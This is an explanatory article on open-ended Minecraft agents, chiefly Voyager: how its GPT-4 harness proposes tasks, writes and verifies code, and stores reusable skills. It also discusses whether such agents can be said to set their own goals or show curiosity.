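# Automatic curricula and skill libraries in open-ended Minecraft agents

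## Minecraft and agents that choose their own tasks

Several research groups have built programs that play Minecraft and choose their own objectives. Each is a language-model agent, which repeatedly prompts a large language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) for what to do next and carries out the answer in the game. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard example. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes a task, meaning one short objective such as "Craft 1 stone pickaxe", then writes code for the task and checks the result. The agent saves working code for reuse.

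An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses a Minecraft agent's next task based on the agent's situation and record, without a human choosing each one. A skill library is a searchable store of the agent's skills, which are saved programs that the agent can call again.

### The game and its tech tree

Minecraft is a sandbox game, which gives players a world and tools but no set course to follow. The Swedish company Mojang Studios released it in full in 2011, and it has sold more than 425 million copies. The world is made of cubes of materials such as dirt, stone, wood, ore and water. Players break the cubes, collect the material, combine it into tools and other items ("crafting"), and build. In survival mode, a player starts with nothing, has to eat, and meets monsters after dark. The software generates the terrain from a random number called a seed as the player explores, so a new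 world has a new map. *Optimus-2* (2025), a paper on a different Minecraft agent, counts 79 kinds of region, such as desert, forest and ocean, and 975 obtainable items in version 1.16.5.

Minecraft does not require players to pursue any particular goal. Killing the final monster, the Ender Dragon, brings up the credits, but players can ignore it or continue playing after they kill it. This freedom makes the game both attractive and awkward for AI research. Unlike chess, Minecraft does not give an agent an objective in its rules, so the objective has to come from somewhere else.

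The game does constrain the order in which things can happen. Players call these constraints the tech tree, and its main sequence runs from wood through stone and iron to diamond. The usual example is the diamond pickaxe. The steps below follow the list in *VistaWise* (2025), a paper on a low-cost Minecraft agent, with the final item added.

| Item | How the player gets it | What the player needs first |
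|---|---|---|
| Logs | Chop a tree, by hand if necessary | Nothing |
| Planks and sticks | Craft planks from logs, sticks from planks | Logs |
| Crafting table | Craft it | Planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft it at the table | Planks, sticks |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone | Wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft it at the table | Cobblestone, sticks |
| Furnace | Craft it at the table | Cobblestone |
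| Iron ore | Mine it underground | Stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingots | Smelt the ore | Furnace, fuel |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft it at the table | Iron ingots, sticks |
| Diamonds | Mine them deep underground | Iron pickaxe |
| Diamond pickaxe | Craft it at the table | Diamonds, sticks |

Every pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of its material, according to the Minecraft Wiki. The chain from wooden to diamond pickaxe therefore takes eight sticks and three each of planks, cobblestones, iron ingots and diamonds, plus a crafting table and a furnace.

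A player who breaks gold or diamond ore with a stone pickaxe gets no gold or diamonds. An agent that skips the iron pickaxe could therefore find a diamond, dig down to it and survive the trip, but still come back without it. The tech tree describes the dependable route but not quite the only one, since about 41 percent of the chests in village toolsmiths' houses contain an iron pickaxe.

The chain of steps to a diamond pickaxe is also long. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, timed proficient human players. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. But the diamond pickaxe took more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, and fewer than half of the 20-minute sessions produced one.

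The best next task depends on where the agent is, so a fixed list sorted by difficulty would not quite solve the ordering problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in a desert, which would do better to learn to harvest sand and cactus before iron.

### Playing by writing programs

Humans play Minecraft by looking at a screen and using a mouse and keyboard, which is very hard for a machine. Baker and colleagues point out that collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even with the tree already in front of the player. They put a random player's chance of doing that at 1 in 2^60, or roughly one in a billion billion.

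Voyager and a number of later agents avoid the problem with PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program join a Minecraft server as a player. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes play through the library. Four agents had the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, which they did as a team in a little over 27 hours. Each agent's model wrote a short program, such as one that walks to certain coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. The program ran in the game and returned text with the player's position, health and inventory, along with whatever the program had found or the error that had stopped it. The model read this text and wrote the next program.

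The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, which is about 670 mouse and keyboard actions at the 20 actions per second of Baker and colleagues' setup. Each player had a program running only about 40 percent of the time and spent the rest reading, thinking and writing.

The library spares the agent a good deal:

- Vision. A program can ask which blocks and creatures are nearby and get exact answers, even for blocks behind solid rock that no human player could see. Finding iron becomes a query, and PrismarineJS advertises that a search for any block takes milliseconds.
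- Keyboard control. One command crafts an item or digs a block, where a human drags items between slots or holds down a button.
- Much of the navigation. A separate plugin plans a route around obstacles and walks it.

The model still has to decide what to do and in what order, and to write correct code. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels with a mouse and keyboard "remains much harder", and Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with pixel-based agents for the same reason. Other papers use setups between these two. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) uses mouse and keyboard controls for most actions but has single commands for crafting and smelting, which succeed whenever the agent holds the right ingredients. Success rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, since getting a diamond may take far more work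 in one setup than in another.

### What changes during a run, and what stays fixed

A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Voyager does not change GPT-4's weights. Wang and colleagues had no access to them and could only exchange text with the model through OpenAI's interface. A model used without changing its weights is called frozen. GPT-4 keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the agent has to store anything it learns during a run outside the model.

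That somewhere else is the harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness builds each request (the prompt), runs the programs that come back, and keeps the records. It also repeats, in every request for a task, a general aim and a set of rules that the designer wrote once, which can be called the standing instruction. In symbols, the choice of a task at step t looks like this:

taskₜ ~ P(task | I, sₜ, mₜ; θ)

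Here θ is the model's weights and I is the standing instruction, both fixed for the whole run. sₜ is the agent's current state in the game, and mₜ is whatever the harness copies into the prompt from its records. The "~" means the model samples its answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different tasks. Apart from this randomness, such an agent can behave differently on its hundredth task than on its first only because s and m have changed.

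The older approach was to store new skills in a network's weights. Training on something new changes the same weights that hold earlier skills and can erase them, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Baker and colleagues encountered it while using reinforcement learning to refine a network they had trained on some 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. Without a penalty for drifting away from the original network, the agent learned to collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables, but got no further. They attribute this to the agent losing later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it practised the early steps and before it had any occasion to use them. With the penalty, and an extra round of training on videos chosen to show players' first few minutes in a new world, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute episodes.

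Files do not interfere with each other in this way. Adding a program for fighting zombies to a folder does not change the program for smelting iron, and a person can open and read either one. The agent may still fail to find the right file when it needs it. The files also hold only part of what the agent uses. GPT-4 already had a great deal of general knowledge about Minecraft from its training text, and Faldor and colleagues list the same kind of prior knowledge among the limitations of their own result.

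### From a list of items to anything one can say

Automatic curricula predate language-model agents and come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, a survey by Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), traces the idea to a 1985 experiment by Selfridge and colleagues on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The controller trained first on long, light poles and then on shorter, heavier ones. The survey defines an automatic curriculum as a mechanism that adapts the choice of learning situations to the learner's current abilities. Formally, it is a function from the history of past interactions to the next task. The designer seeks the function that maximizes the learner's performance on a set of target tasks after a given amount of training.

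*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) was an early test of automatic curricula in Minecraft. It used five hand-made layouts, from one room with a target in it to four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent trained only on the last layout made no progress. With an automatic curriculum over all five, an agent did about as well as one that followed a schedule the researchers had designed by hand.

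Voyager's curriculum descends directly from work at OpenAI. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to fetch any of 107 Minecraft items on command. They also argued that the order of tasks matters. Suppose N tasks form a chain, and an agent that has mastered one can learn the next but not the one after that. If the trainer picks tasks at random, only one attempt in N goes to a task the agent can currently learn from, so training needs at least N times as much experience as it would if the trainer always picked that task.

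Their results support this, though most of the improvement came from a bonus for collecting items the agent had not yet mastered. With random selection, the agent learned 17 of the 107 items without the bonus and about 70 with it. Replacing random selection with a curriculum that favoured items whose success rate had recently changed, while keeping the bonus, raised the total to 82. An item counted as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5 percent of attempts. Each condition had a single run, since one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

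This curriculum chose tasks automatically, but only from a list that people had written. The agent received its target as a row of zeros with a single one marking the target's position in the list. The list had no position for "build a shelter before dark", and none could be added during a run. It had originally included six more items that turned out to be impossible for the agent to obtain. The survey by Portelas and colleagues describes predefined goals as the usual practice in the field.

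Language models removed the need for a fixed list of goals. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) built an agent for a text-based kitchen game in which a language model both invented the goals and judged whether the agent had reached them. They wrote that the set of possible goals "includes all goals expressible with language". The judging matters as much as the inventing, because under the older methods somebody had to write a check for every goal, and it is not obvious how to write one for "tidy up the kitchen". *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that goals in words can also be more abstract than goals defined by a state of the game.

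Most of the unlimited goals an agent could pursue are pointless. *OMNI* (2023) describes how a curriculum that looks only for tasks the agent can learn may keep choosing endless variations of dull ones. Its method uses a language model to judge which tasks a human would find interesting, and multiplies the chance of selecting any other task by 0.001. Colas and colleagues likewise treat the language model as a crude stand-in for human interests and common sense. So when a model proposes a sensible next task in Minecraft, its judgment presumably comes partly from the people who wrote the text it learned from.

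It is hard to say whose goals Voyager's tasks are. Wang and colleagues write that Voyager seeks out tasks "in a self-driven manner", and no human picks the individual tasks. On one view, that is enough to say the agent sets its own goals. But according to the same paper, GPT-4 generates the curriculum from an overarching goal, "discovering as many diverse things as possible", which the designers wrote and which does not change during the run. On another view, then, the agent is carrying out an instruction to explore, and the tasks only fill in the details.

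The skill library is meant to make the agent more capable, so that a program for smelting iron can become one line in a program for making an iron pickaxe. Over a long run, it may also change which tasks the agent chooses. An agent that can reach diamonds ends up in different places, with different items and a different record of successes, and all of this goes into the prompt for its next task. The agent might therefore go on to do quite different things, even though its weights and standing instruction haven't changed.

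## How Voyager picks a task, writes code and stores a skill

Voyager is a loop of ordinary code that uses separate requests to ask language models to propose a task, write a program for it, and judge whether the program completed the task. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), which describes a version of Voyager that adds screenshots, calls the models in these three roles the curriculum agent, the action agent and the critic agent. In the 2023 system, all three are the same frozen GPT-4 with different instructions. GPT-3.5, an older model that cost a fifteenth as much, does simpler jobs such as describing a finished program.

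To keep costs down, the harness starts each request from scratch, with fixed instructions followed by the current information.

### The main loop

Wang and colleagues give the whole algorithm in their appendix. In shortened form it looks like this:

```
completed = [], failed = [], library = {}

repeat:
    task = propose_task(state, completed, failed)
    code, feedback, errors, critique = nothing yet

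    up to 4 times, stopping at the first success:
        skills = find_skills(library, task, feedback)
        code = write_code(task, state, skills,
                          code, feedback, errors, critique)
        state, feedback, errors = run_in_game(code)
        success, critique = verify(task, state)

    if success:  add code to library, add task to completed
    otherwise:   add task to failed
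```

Each pass through the inner loop, which generates and runs code once, is called a prompting iteration. Wang and colleagues measure the agent's speed in these iterations, and their main runs lasted 160. Each task gets at most four iterations, so a run can attempt between 40 and 160 tasks. A task that succeeds on the first attempt takes three calls to GPT-4 (one to choose the task, one to write the code and one to judge the result), while a task that fails four times takes nine.

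Smyth and Suglia give the default limit as three failures, but the limit in the 2023 paper is four rounds. They may be counting only the refinements, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere describe four rounds as a first attempt plus three refinements.

When a task ends, the harness clears the feedback, errors and critique. If the program succeeded, the harness adds it to the library. After four failures, it saves only the task's name, on the failed list, and none of the code. The game does not reset between tasks, so the agent begins the next one where it is, with the items it is carrying. Death matters less than it does for a human player because the agent respawns on nearby ground and keeps its inventory.

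### Choosing the task

The request for a task opens with the standing instruction, which sets a general aim of discovery and some rules about what to propose. Then comes the agent's state:

- its inventory, equipment and position
- the kinds of block and creature within 32 blocks, and other kinds of block it has seen recently
- the biome (the type of region), the time of day, and its health and hunger
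- any chests it has seen, with their contents if it has opened them

The prompt then lists the tasks the agent has completed and the tasks it has failed, and labels the failed tasks as too hard. GPT-4 has to reason about the agent's progress in writing before it names the next task.

The prompt also contains questions and answers about Minecraft, which GPT-3.5 generates beforehand. Given the agent's state and both task lists, GPT-3.5 writes five to ten questions that might help with choosing a task. Each question has to make sense to somebody who cannot see the agent's situation, so a question about the biome has to name it, as in "What are the blocks that I can find in the sparse jungle?", rather than refer to "my current biome". GPT-3.5 also names a concept for each question, such as "sparse jungle", which the harness uses to look up a page in a stored copy of a Minecraft wiki. In a separate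 request, GPT-3.5 answers the question using that page and what it learned in training, or replies that the answer is unknown. Wang and colleagues call the wiki optional because GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about the game in training.

At the start of a run, GPT-4 gets only a small part of all this. The harness adds the rest as the number of completed tasks goes up:

| Completed tasks | What the harness adds to the request for a task |
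|---|---|
| 0 | Core inventory, equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | Full inventory |
| 10 | Recently seen blocks, biome |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, questions and answers |

The core inventory covers only logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables, furnaces, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes. Wang and colleagues used the same schedule in all their experiments, so that the agent would start with basic skills and move on to more varied ones.

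This warm-up schedule is a human contribution to the automatic curriculum. It doesn't specify any tasks, but someone who knew Minecraft designed it to focus a beginner on wood, stone and tools. If the agent picks up a flower or a fish during its first few tasks, the prompt for the next task leaves it out. After ten completed tasks, the prompt still omits the hunger bar, so hunger can't affect the choice of the next task even if the agent is starving. The biome is also missing at first, although the list of nearby blocks would still include sand and cactus if the agent started in a desert.

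A language model's temperature setting controls how often it departs from the most likely next word, and at 0 it hardly ever does. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 when asking the model to propose a task, to get more varied tasks, and to 0 for every other request.

GPT-4 must name the next task in a single short phrase, typically a verb, a quantity and an object. The suggested verbs are mine, craft, smelt, kill, cook and equip. The prompt rules out tasks that Voyager could check only by sight, such as placing torches. Voyager does not seem to test whether a task is possible before trying it. When GPT-4 occasionally asked for a copper sword or chestplate, which did not exist in the game, the agent could find that out only by failing.

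In the published algorithm, GPT-4 proposes every task, including the first. Smyth and Suglia, who built on Voyager's code, write that in their version the agent always starts by getting one wooden log, before the model begins choosing tasks. This probably makes little difference, since the sample answer in Voyager's original prompt also sends an agent with an empty inventory to get a log.

A second possible exception appears in one of the sample verdicts that Wang and colleagues wrote for the verification prompt. The task is to put useless items into a chest. The verdict is a failure because the agent still has 28 of its 36 inventory slots full and the limit is 20, a number that the task's wording doesn't mention. A rule in the harness might have set both the task and the limit, but the curriculum prompt also lets GPT-4 propose chest tasks, so the example doesn't show whether this task is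 an exception.

### Writing the code

After Voyager picks a task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to do it. GPT-4 then uses the task, the advice, the agent's state and programs it can draw on to write a new JavaScript function.

Some of these programs are control primitives, eight basic commands that the designers wrote on top of Mineflayer. They make the agent explore in one direction until a condition is met, mine a block, craft an item, place an item, smelt an item, kill a creature, and move items into or out of a chest. The prompt includes simplified source code for most of them, so they also show GPT-4 how to write code for Mineflayer. GPT-4 may also call some of Mineflayer's own functions, for instance to fish, sleep or eat.

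The other programs are the agent's own. The harness adds the five stored skills that look most relevant to the task.

A set of rules goes with all this. Among other things, GPT-4 has to:

- use the supplied commands where they exist, instead of the raw Mineflayer calls beneath them
- write functions general enough for later programs to reuse, and check for each required item before using it
- avoid infinite loops
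- search for blocks no more than 32 blocks away, with the added remark "Do not cheat"

The last rule limits the advantage of a library that can report exactly where ore lies behind solid rock.

The published skills do not always follow these rules, which are only requests. One skill for mining deepslate, a hard stone found deep underground, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one. A fishing skill keeps searching for water until it finds some, however long that takes.

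In each reply, GPT-4 explains what went wrong in the previous attempt, if there was one, then sets out a plan and writes the code. The harness then runs the program to the end. Smyth and Suglia consider this a weakness of the design, because the model gets no feedback during the run and so cannot adjust what it is doing. If step two of ten fails, the remaining eight may still run.

Three kinds of feedback come back to GPT-4 for the next round:

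- **Environment feedback** consists of messages the program posts to the game's chat. The designers built many of these into the primitives. If the agent tries to make an iron chestplate with one ingot, the crafting command reports that it needs seven more. GPT-4 also has to put progress messages into its own code.
- **Execution errors** come from the software that runs the JavaScript. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe. Acacia is a type of wood, but Minecraft has only one wooden axe, whatever the wood. The program stopped with an error about an unknown item, and GPT-4 changed the code to craft a wooden axe.
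- **A critique** comes from the verification request, which says in words what the agent still has to do.

The first two can miss a failure. If a program looks for a pig for a minute, finds none and stops, it hasn't crashed and may not have posted anything useful. Something still has to check whether the agent completed the task.

### Checking the result

GPT-4 makes that decision during self-verification, the second request it receives in each round. The prompt contains the task, GPT-3.5's advice and the agent's state after the program has run. Wang and colleagues left out nearby creatures and recently seen blocks because they considered them useless for verification. The prompt also omits the code and the chat messages. GPT-4 replies with its reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, after a failure, a critique.

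Voyager has no hand-written test for each new task, so the prompt includes examples of how to judge success. In one, an agent asked to mine three logs passes because it has two oak logs and two spruce logs, which is more than enough. In another, an agent asked to craft a wooden pickaxe has the materials but no pickaxe, so it fails and gets the critique that it should craft one at a crafting table.

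Other examples rely on indirect evidence. An agent that has rotten flesh in its inventory counts as having killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as having eaten. These are reasonable guesses, but the request does not include the inventory from before the program ran, so an agent that still had rotten flesh from an earlier fight could pass a zombie task without fighting anything.

Tasks that ask for "more" of something are awkward for the same reason. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026), a developer's notes on the public code, lists skills from Voyager's published libraries such as mineThreeMoreOakLogs and obtainOneMoreAcaciaLog. GPT-4 names its functions after their tasks, so the agent presumably had tasks like "Mine three more oak logs". A final count of five logs does not show whether the agent has just mined three of them. Smyth and Suglia ran into confusion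 over the inventory in their version, and changed the curriculum prompt to ask for the total the agent should end up with.

A failed program that passes verification goes into the library, and its task goes on the completed list. If a working program fails verification four times, the agent loses the code, and later requests for a new task describe this one as too hard. Wang and colleagues report that verification sometimes rejected working programs, for example when GPT-4 did not recognize string in the inventory as evidence of a dead spider. GPT-4 can still propose a failed task again later.

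The verdict also has to be in a format the harness can read. When Smyth and Suglia replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o, the model did not keep to the required format, so they had to add an explicit instruction about the format.

### Storing a skill and finding it again

Voyager adds a program to its library only if the program passes verification. GPT-3.5 describes what the program does in at most six sentences, without using the function's name. An embedding model converts this description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even if they share few words. "Dig up some iron" and "mine iron ore with a stone pickaxe" should have similar embeddings, while the embedding of "catch five fish" should be very different from both.

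The library stores each embedding as a key, with the program as its value. To search it, the harness needs a query, which it makes by joining GPT-3.5's advice on the current task to the latest environment feedback. It turns this text into an embedding too, and looks for the stored keys closest to it. A common measure of closeness for a query q and a key k is the cosine of the angle between them:

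similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Voyager adds the five skills with the closest keys to GPT-4's prompt.

The search runs again in every round. In the first round there is no feedback yet, so the query is only the advice. If the first program fails for lack of planks, the message about planks becomes part of the next query, so a skill for making planks is more likely to be among the five retrieved.

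Wang and colleagues tested retrieval on 309 samples. The right skill ranked first in 80.2 percent of them and in the top five in 96.5 percent. They do not explain how they decided which skill was right. Still, the gap is a good reason to send five programs instead of one.

In each round, GPT-4 receives only the top five skills from the library, rather than a list of everything the agent can do. Later systems often work differently. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes the Agent Skills format, in which each skill is a folder with a file of instructions. The agent loads a short summary of every skill when it starts and reads a skill's full instructions only when it needs them. People still write most of those skills by hand, whereas Voyager's agent wrote its own.

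A stored skill can call another by name, like any function. The published fishing skill checks the inventory for a fishing rod and, if there is none, calls craftFishingRod. The published smelting skill calls craftFurnace in the same way. Neither contains the code of the skill it calls, so the harness has to supply that code when the program runs.

A stored skill can fail in other situations, because passing verification shows only that it worked in one run. For example, the published skill for crafting planks looks for a log in the inventory, records its wood type, and crafts planks of that type. If there is no log, the skill calls mineWoodLog to get one but does not check the inventory again. It therefore has no wood type on record and fails when it tries to craft planks of an undefined type. Presumably the agent already had a log when the program passed verification, so that part of the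 code had never run.

Many skills are also less general than the prompt specifies. The developer's list includes both mineEightCobblestone and mineTenCobblestone, though one function that took the number as an input could replace both. The prompt itself makes this likely because it requires functions to take the agent as their only input, so a program written for "Mine 8 cobblestone" must contain the number eight.

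Wang and colleagues give only a hint of what happens when the agent learns the same skill twice. They label one published skill smeltFiveRawIronV2, although its function is called smeltFiveRawIron. This looks like a second version of an earlier skill, but they do not explain whether it replaced the first. The answer would affect any other skill that calls smeltFiveRawIron by name.

### One full pass: a stone shovel

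Wang and colleagues print the feedback and repaired code for a stone shovel and mention a stored skill by that name. The other details below are an illustration of how the published loop would handle the task.

**Task.** The agent has cobblestone but no planks or sticks. GPT-4 proposes "Craft 1 stone shovel".

When the task is to craft a stone shovel, for example, Voyager uses GPT-3.5 to generate advice on what the agent needs, which is cobblestone, two sticks and a crafting table. Voyager then converts this advice into an embedding and retrieves the five closest skills from its library.

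GPT-4's first program is a function that crafts sticks and then the shovel. Both steps fail, but the crafting command does not crash. Instead, it posts two chat messages, one saying that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks and the other that it needs two more sticks to make the shovel.

The first verdict is that the task is not complete, because the inventory contains no shovel. The agent receives a critique with instructions to get some planks and make sticks before it tries again.

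**Repair.** GPT-4 receives its old code, the two messages and the critique, along with a fresh selection of skills. The messages point to the missing planks as the root of the problem. The new program works like this:

```
if the agent has fewer than 2 sticks:
    if it has fewer than 2 acacia planks:
        mine an acacia log and make planks from it
    make sticks
make the stone shovel
```

**Second verdict.** The inventory now contains a stone shovel, so the program passes.

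GPT-3.5 writes a description of the function, and the harness saves the code with the embedding of that description as its key. The harness also adds "Craft 1 stone shovel" to the list of completed tasks. The task took two prompting iterations.

**Reuse.** Later, GPT-4 proposes digging up gravel. GPT-3.5's advice mentions a shovel, which brings the shovel skill into the top five retrieved skills. GPT-4 can now write a program that checks for a shovel and, if there isn't one, calls the stored function.

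The skill is still partly specific to the place where the agent learned it. The printed code counts only acacia planks and mines only acacia logs, presumably because acacia trees grew nearby. An agent that reused it in a birch forest, with a stack of birch planks but no sticks, would ignore the planks and look for an acacia tree. It probably wouldn't find one, because the mining command reaches only 32 blocks. The agent would then have to notice the problem from the feedback and write new code.

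### Which records reach which request

The three GPT-4 requests draw on different records:

| Record | Choosing a task | Writing code | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed and failed tasks | Yes | No | No |
| State of the agent and its surroundings | Yes, in stages | Yes | Yes, in part |
| Questions and answers about the game | Yes, after 15 completed tasks | No | No |
| GPT-3.5's advice on the task | No | Yes | Yes |
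| Code of stored skills | No | Five skills | No |
| Code and errors from the last round | No | Yes | No |
| Chat messages from the last round | No | Yes | No |
| Critique from the last round | No | Yes | No |

So the request that chooses a task contains no skill code, no descriptions of skills and no count of how many there are. The library affects only how the agent carries out a task that GPT-4 has already chosen. In symbols:

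taskₜ ~ P(task | I, sₜ, Cₜ, Fₜ, Qₜ; θ)

codeₜ ~ P(code | J, taskₜ, sₜ, aₜ, top5(Lₜ), rₜ; θ)

As before, I is the standing instruction, sₜ is the agent's state and θ stands for the model's fixed weights. Cₜ and Fₜ are the lists of completed and failed tasks, and Qₜ is the set of questions and answers. In the second line, J is the fixed set of coding instructions, aₜ is the advice generated by GPT-3.5 and rₜ is everything returned from the previous round. Lₜ is the library, which appears only in the second line.

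It can still influence the next task indirectly, through the agent's state and the list of completed tasks. That list also shows roughly what the library contains, because every success adds one entry to each. From the line "Craft 1 stone shovel", GPT-4 could reasonably conclude that the agent can make another, but it would not learn that the program only works near acacia trees.

Voyager's public code lets a user start an agent in a new world with another agent's skill library but without the record of the tasks that agent chose. MineDojo, the project that hosts the code, gives instructions for two modes. In the learning mode, the agent runs the full loop and can later resume from a saved checkpoint. The second mode has no automatic curriculum. The user loads a finished skill library and types in a task such as "Craft a diamond pickaxe". The program breaks the task into smaller goals, and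 the agent works through them with the loaded skills. MineDojo tells users to keep the new run's records in a different folder from the library and not to resume the old run, "because this is not learning".

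## The case that the agent sets its own goals

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager as an agent with "self-driven goals". They contrast it with earlier Minecraft planners, which broke a given task into steps by following the game's recipes. Voyager's curriculum instead develops from the bottom up, "driven by curiosity". They also expect a good curriculum to encourage intrinsic motivation, a drive to do something for its own sake. In 2023 they presented the work at a workshop on intrinsically motivated open-ended learning at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

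The Voyager paper calls its curriculum an "in-context form" of novelty search, a family of methods that reward a program for behaving differently from earlier attempts and give it no credit for getting closer to an objective. These methods normally need a formula to measure how different two behaviours are. Voyager instead relies on GPT-4 to propose something that isn't on its list of completed tasks, and the search is "in-context" because this happens through the text of the prompt.

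### What makes an agent autotelic

Much of this vocabulary comes from developmental robotics, which tries to build machines that learn as children do. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Colas, Karch and colleagues set out the theory and distinguish two kinds of intrinsic motivation. Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for what it finds out, for example when something surprises it or its predictions improve. Competence-based motivation rewards an agent for reaching goals that it generated. They call agents with competence-based motivation autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

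A goal in this theory is a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact representation of the goal, such as a sentence or a target position, and R is a function that measures the agent's progress towards it. For "Craft 1 stone pickaxe", z could be that phrase, and R could return 1 if the inventory contains a stone pickaxe and 0 otherwise. An agent with only z couldn't tell success from failure. Colas and colleagues also take from psychology the idea that an organism is committed to its goals, so a goal has to influence what the agent does.

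Voyager matches the description quite well:

| What an autotelic agent does | How Voyager does it |
|---|---|
| Represents the goal | A short phrase, such as "Craft 1 stone pickaxe" |
| Generates and selects it | GPT-4 writes the phrase in reply to the curriculum prompt |
| Pursues it | GPT-4 writes code for the task and rewrites it after a failure |
| Judges success | A separate request to GPT-4 produces a verdict |
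| Drops it or tries again | The harness drops the task after four failed rounds, and GPT-4 may propose it again later |

Wang and colleagues describe self-verification as the mechanism for deciding when to move on to a new task. When they removed it, the agent discovered 73 percent fewer items.

Voyager fits the survey's general algorithm less closely in how it learns. After each attempt, an agent following that algorithm updates its goal representations, success function and way of choosing goals. Voyager's only equivalent is adding an entry to a list.

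Still, the survey by Colas and colleagues defines "autotelic" broadly. An agent qualifies if it selects its own goals, even if people supplied the possible goals and the success checks. Their example is Agent57, an Atari-playing program that chooses before each training episode how to weight the game's rewards against its own rewards for exploring. Its designers never described this choice as a goal, but Agent57 is autotelic if one counts the mechanism that makes the choice as part of the agent.

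Whether Voyager sets its own goals depends largely on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole program, including the harness and the standing instruction, its tasks come from inside it, but if it is only the part that writes code, they come from outside. The first reading is more natural, because without the harness nothing acts in Minecraft for any length of time. But it may give the view that Voyager sets its own goals more support than it deserves, since anyone can describe a program as setting its own goals by counting whatever supplies them as part of the program.

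### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent that can choose any goal needs a way to avoid wasting its time. Some goals are trivial, some are impossible, and some depend on skills that the agent doesn't have yet. A common answer in this tradition is learning progress, the change in the agent's success rate on a goal:

LPₜ(g) = Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g)

Pₜ(g) is the probability that the agent succeeds at goal g now, and Pₜ₋ₖ(g) is the same probability k attempts earlier. The agent would ideally use its future progress, but that can't be measured yet, so it uses recent progress as an estimate. Many methods take the absolute value of the change in probability, so the agent also returns to goals it has started to get worse at.

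Suppose an agent has five possible tasks and picks each one in proportion to its absolute learning progress. The numbers here are invented:

| Task | Earlier success | Current success | Absolute progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft planks | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 30% | 70% | 0.4 | 50% |
| Smelt iron | 10% | 30% | 0.2 | 25% |
| Catch a fish | 80% | 60% | 0.2 | 25% |
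| Craft a diamond pickaxe | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The agent spends half its time on the stone pickaxe, where it is improving fastest, and a quarter on fishing, where it is getting worse. It ignores planks because it has nothing left to learn about them. It also ignores the diamond pickaxe, so it would never notice if it became able to learn that task. To avoid this, agents make some choices at random. If a fifth of the choices are random, the agent picks the diamond pickaxe 4 percent of the time and the stone pickaxe 44 percent of the time.

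A rule based on learning progress also avoids tasks that depend only on luck. An agent that opens one toolsmith's chest to look for an iron pickaxe will find one about 41 percent of the time, however long it practises. A rule that favours tasks of medium difficulty would keep choosing this task, while one based on learning progress would soon stop choosing it.

Voyager doesn't calculate anything like this. It keeps no success rates, so GPT-4 has to estimate what the agent is ready to learn.

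Language models may not be good at choosing their own goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. They then took a surprise test on all six. People gradually explored and learned recipes for different potions, although they earned nothing extra for it. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe that worked and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with nearly perfect test scores.

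Repeating a solved task is the opposite of following learning progress. Voyager's prompt discourages such repetition by listing completed tasks and asking for diverse discoveries, so some of what looks like the agent's curiosity comes from the designers' wording. The potion game doesn't show that the models lacked goals of their own, since an agent can set its own goals and still choose poorly.

"Curiosity" may be too strong a word for Voyager anyway. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would reserve it for agents that meet four conditions:

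- The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Those predictions improve through what it observes during the run.
- It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text the model currently has in front of it.

Voyager keeps its skills, but it has no separate predictive model and doesn't choose tasks by how much they would improve one. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically", by sampling from a fixed distribution. This is a good objection, but it is weaker against the claim that Voyager sets its own goals. Competence-based motivation concerns what an agent can do, and an agent can get better at smelting iron without getting better at predicting how furnaces behave.

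### Two language-model agents in this tradition

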